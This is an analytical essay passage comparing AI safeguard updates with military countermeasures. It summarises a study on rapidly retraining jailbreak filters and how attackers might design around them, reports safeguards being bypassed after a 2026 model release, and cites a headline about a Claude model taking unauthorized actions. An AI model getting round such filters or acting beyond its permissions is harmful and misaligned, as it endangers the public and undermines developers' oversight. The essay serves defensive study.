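AI developers already update fixed tools in this way. Many protect their models with a filter, a separate AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look like attempts at misuse. A filter is close to what Drexler calls a service, because it has one job and its developers improve it from outside. One of its main uses is to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to provide harmful information it would normally withhold.

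No fixed defence had stopped every jailbreak, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well developers could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. They used three language models, each with a filter on incoming requests, and six known jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, another language model wrote 1,000 variations on the observed examples. The researchers compared five ways of using this material to update the defence, testing each on new jailbreaks that used the same strategies, variants the defence had not seen, and harmless requests.

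Retraining the filter on the variations together with harmless requests worked best. Given one example of each strategy, this method cut the success rate of new jailbreaks by 99.6 percent and that of the unseen variants by 93.6 percent. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before, although the real increase may be larger because the harmless requests used in retraining and testing came from the same collection. Retraining without the variations left an average success rate of 12 percent across both kinds of jailbreak, compared with about 1.3 percent when all 1,000 variations were used.

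These variations serve the same purpose as a wider entry in a threat library, which catches a radar even if its pulse rate shifts a little. The harmless requests correspond to the merchant ships in the invented Radar K example, where a careless entry would have caused false alarms. But after a 93.6 percent reduction, about one in 16 of the variants that used to work still gets through, so an attacker with 20 such variants could expect one to succeed.

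"Rapid" here refers to how few examples the filter needed, not to how long the update took. Peng and colleagues assumed that developers could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which leaves out the slowest part of many military updates. The RAF, for example, waited a long time for an SN-2 radar to examine. The attackers in the experiment also did not react to the new filter, and Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the method works may be able to design jailbreaks around it.

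By 2026 filters were part of major releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that June with new filters that could stop the main model from responding, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Boing Boing's *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* reports that questions the filters flagged in fields such as cybersecurity and biology went to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. People apparently got round the safeguards soon after the release, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*.

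The 5 percent figure measures how often the filters were triggered, not how much misuse they stopped or how quickly Anthropic could update them. It also indicates the burden on users, since the filters could send up to 50,000 of every million sessions to the weaker model, many of them probably harmless. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic changed course within days after critics objected that it was downgrading some requests without telling users. American troops in Iraq switched off jammers that blocked their own radios, and users whose requests repeatedly trigger a filter may similarly move to a model with weaker safeguards.

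### Holding back the model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the aim was to let safety measures keep up with development. The pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful activity, according to *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026).

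The pause reduces the harm people can do while the filters are inadequate, though it does not make the filters faster to update. If a filter needs another 30 days of work and a million people use the model in that time, there are 30 million user-days in which somebody could get past the filter. Limiting access to 1,000 people reduces that to 30,000, and the developer can choose people who are unlikely to misuse the model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had already released some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

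Armed forces also reduced their exposure when they had no good countermeasure. The British army moved most of its troops and supplies in south Armagh by helicopter, and Israel's air force stopped attacking the defended bridges over the Suez Canal. Both gave up something they wanted, just as Anthropic's pause denies the public the benefits of a better model. But a developer has more freedom than an army at war because it can decide when to release a model, while an enemy may attack before the army is ready.

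A pause by one company does not address misuse of its competitors' models or cover use inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but its staff were using it heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A filter for outside customers would not address the risk that such a model itself behaves badly.

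That second risk prompted a separate decision by Anthropic. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects that included alignment. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. In the simple model, this is an attempt to give the defence more time by slowing the growth of the threat.

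Holding a model back also leaves the defence with fewer attacks to learn from. Peng and colleagues' method needs real examples of jailbreaks, and a model that few people can use will produce few of them. The developer can hire testers to attack it, but they may not think of everything that millions of users would try. Air forces have the same problem with war reserve modes. Releasing the model to a limited group and gradually expanding access is a reasonable compromise, as long as the developer watches closely and can halt the expansion.

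### How AI defence differs

The most helpful difference between AI defences and military ones is how quickly a fix can spread. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change the filter for every user at once. Nobody has to fetch a file from a classified network or wait three days for ground crews to load it, and no unit can miss the notice, as one did at Red Flag. One of the main arguments for military equipment that learns on its own is that an aircraft may be out of contact when it meets a new threat. That argument is weaker for a model that its developer can update directly. However, a faulty update also reaches everyone at once, and developers cannot force an update on people who have downloaded a model and run it themselves.

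Digital attacks spread quickly too, which hurts the defence. Jammers in Iraq kept some of their value because not every bomb maker changed triggers at once. Anyone can copy a jailbreak within minutes after it appears online, so AI defences may get little of this partial protection. Publication helps developers find the jailbreak, but the most dangerous attackers have good reason to keep theirs secret.

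Private testing also favours attackers. A North Vietnamese missile crew had to fire at real aircraft to find out whether a new tactic worked, and the Americans could learn from each attempt. Someone with a downloaded model similar to the target can try thousands of prompts without the developer seeing any of them until one is used in an attack. Attackers can therefore get round each fix more quickly, and developers find it harder to notice a new method early. The advantage shrinks if attackers have to practise on the developer's service, where every attempt can leave a record. Interconnects notes that Fable 5 came with a requirement to retain data, which could let developers search old conversations for the first signs of a new method.

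The biggest problem for any defence that depends on updates is how much harm its worst failure could do. An army can lose a truck or a bomber, study what happened and carry on. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough where a single answer could cause great damage, such as by helping somebody make a biological weapon. Rapid response works better when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges that the developer can interrupt. Even a filter that worked 99.9 percent of the time would leave almost nine unprotected hours a year. That might be acceptable for insults or minor fraud, but not for help with a weapon that could kill millions.

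A defence against such attacks has to work the first time, and Carlsmith expects planning to be most useful when there is little chance for trial and error. But a planning agent would also have to get it right the first time, including when to stop, and testers could not present it with every surprise in advance. If the agent had wide powers, its mistakes could do as much damage as the attack. Against the worst kinds of misuse, it is safer to prepare defences before release and hold back a model whose filters are not ready than to rely on quick updates or a general agent.
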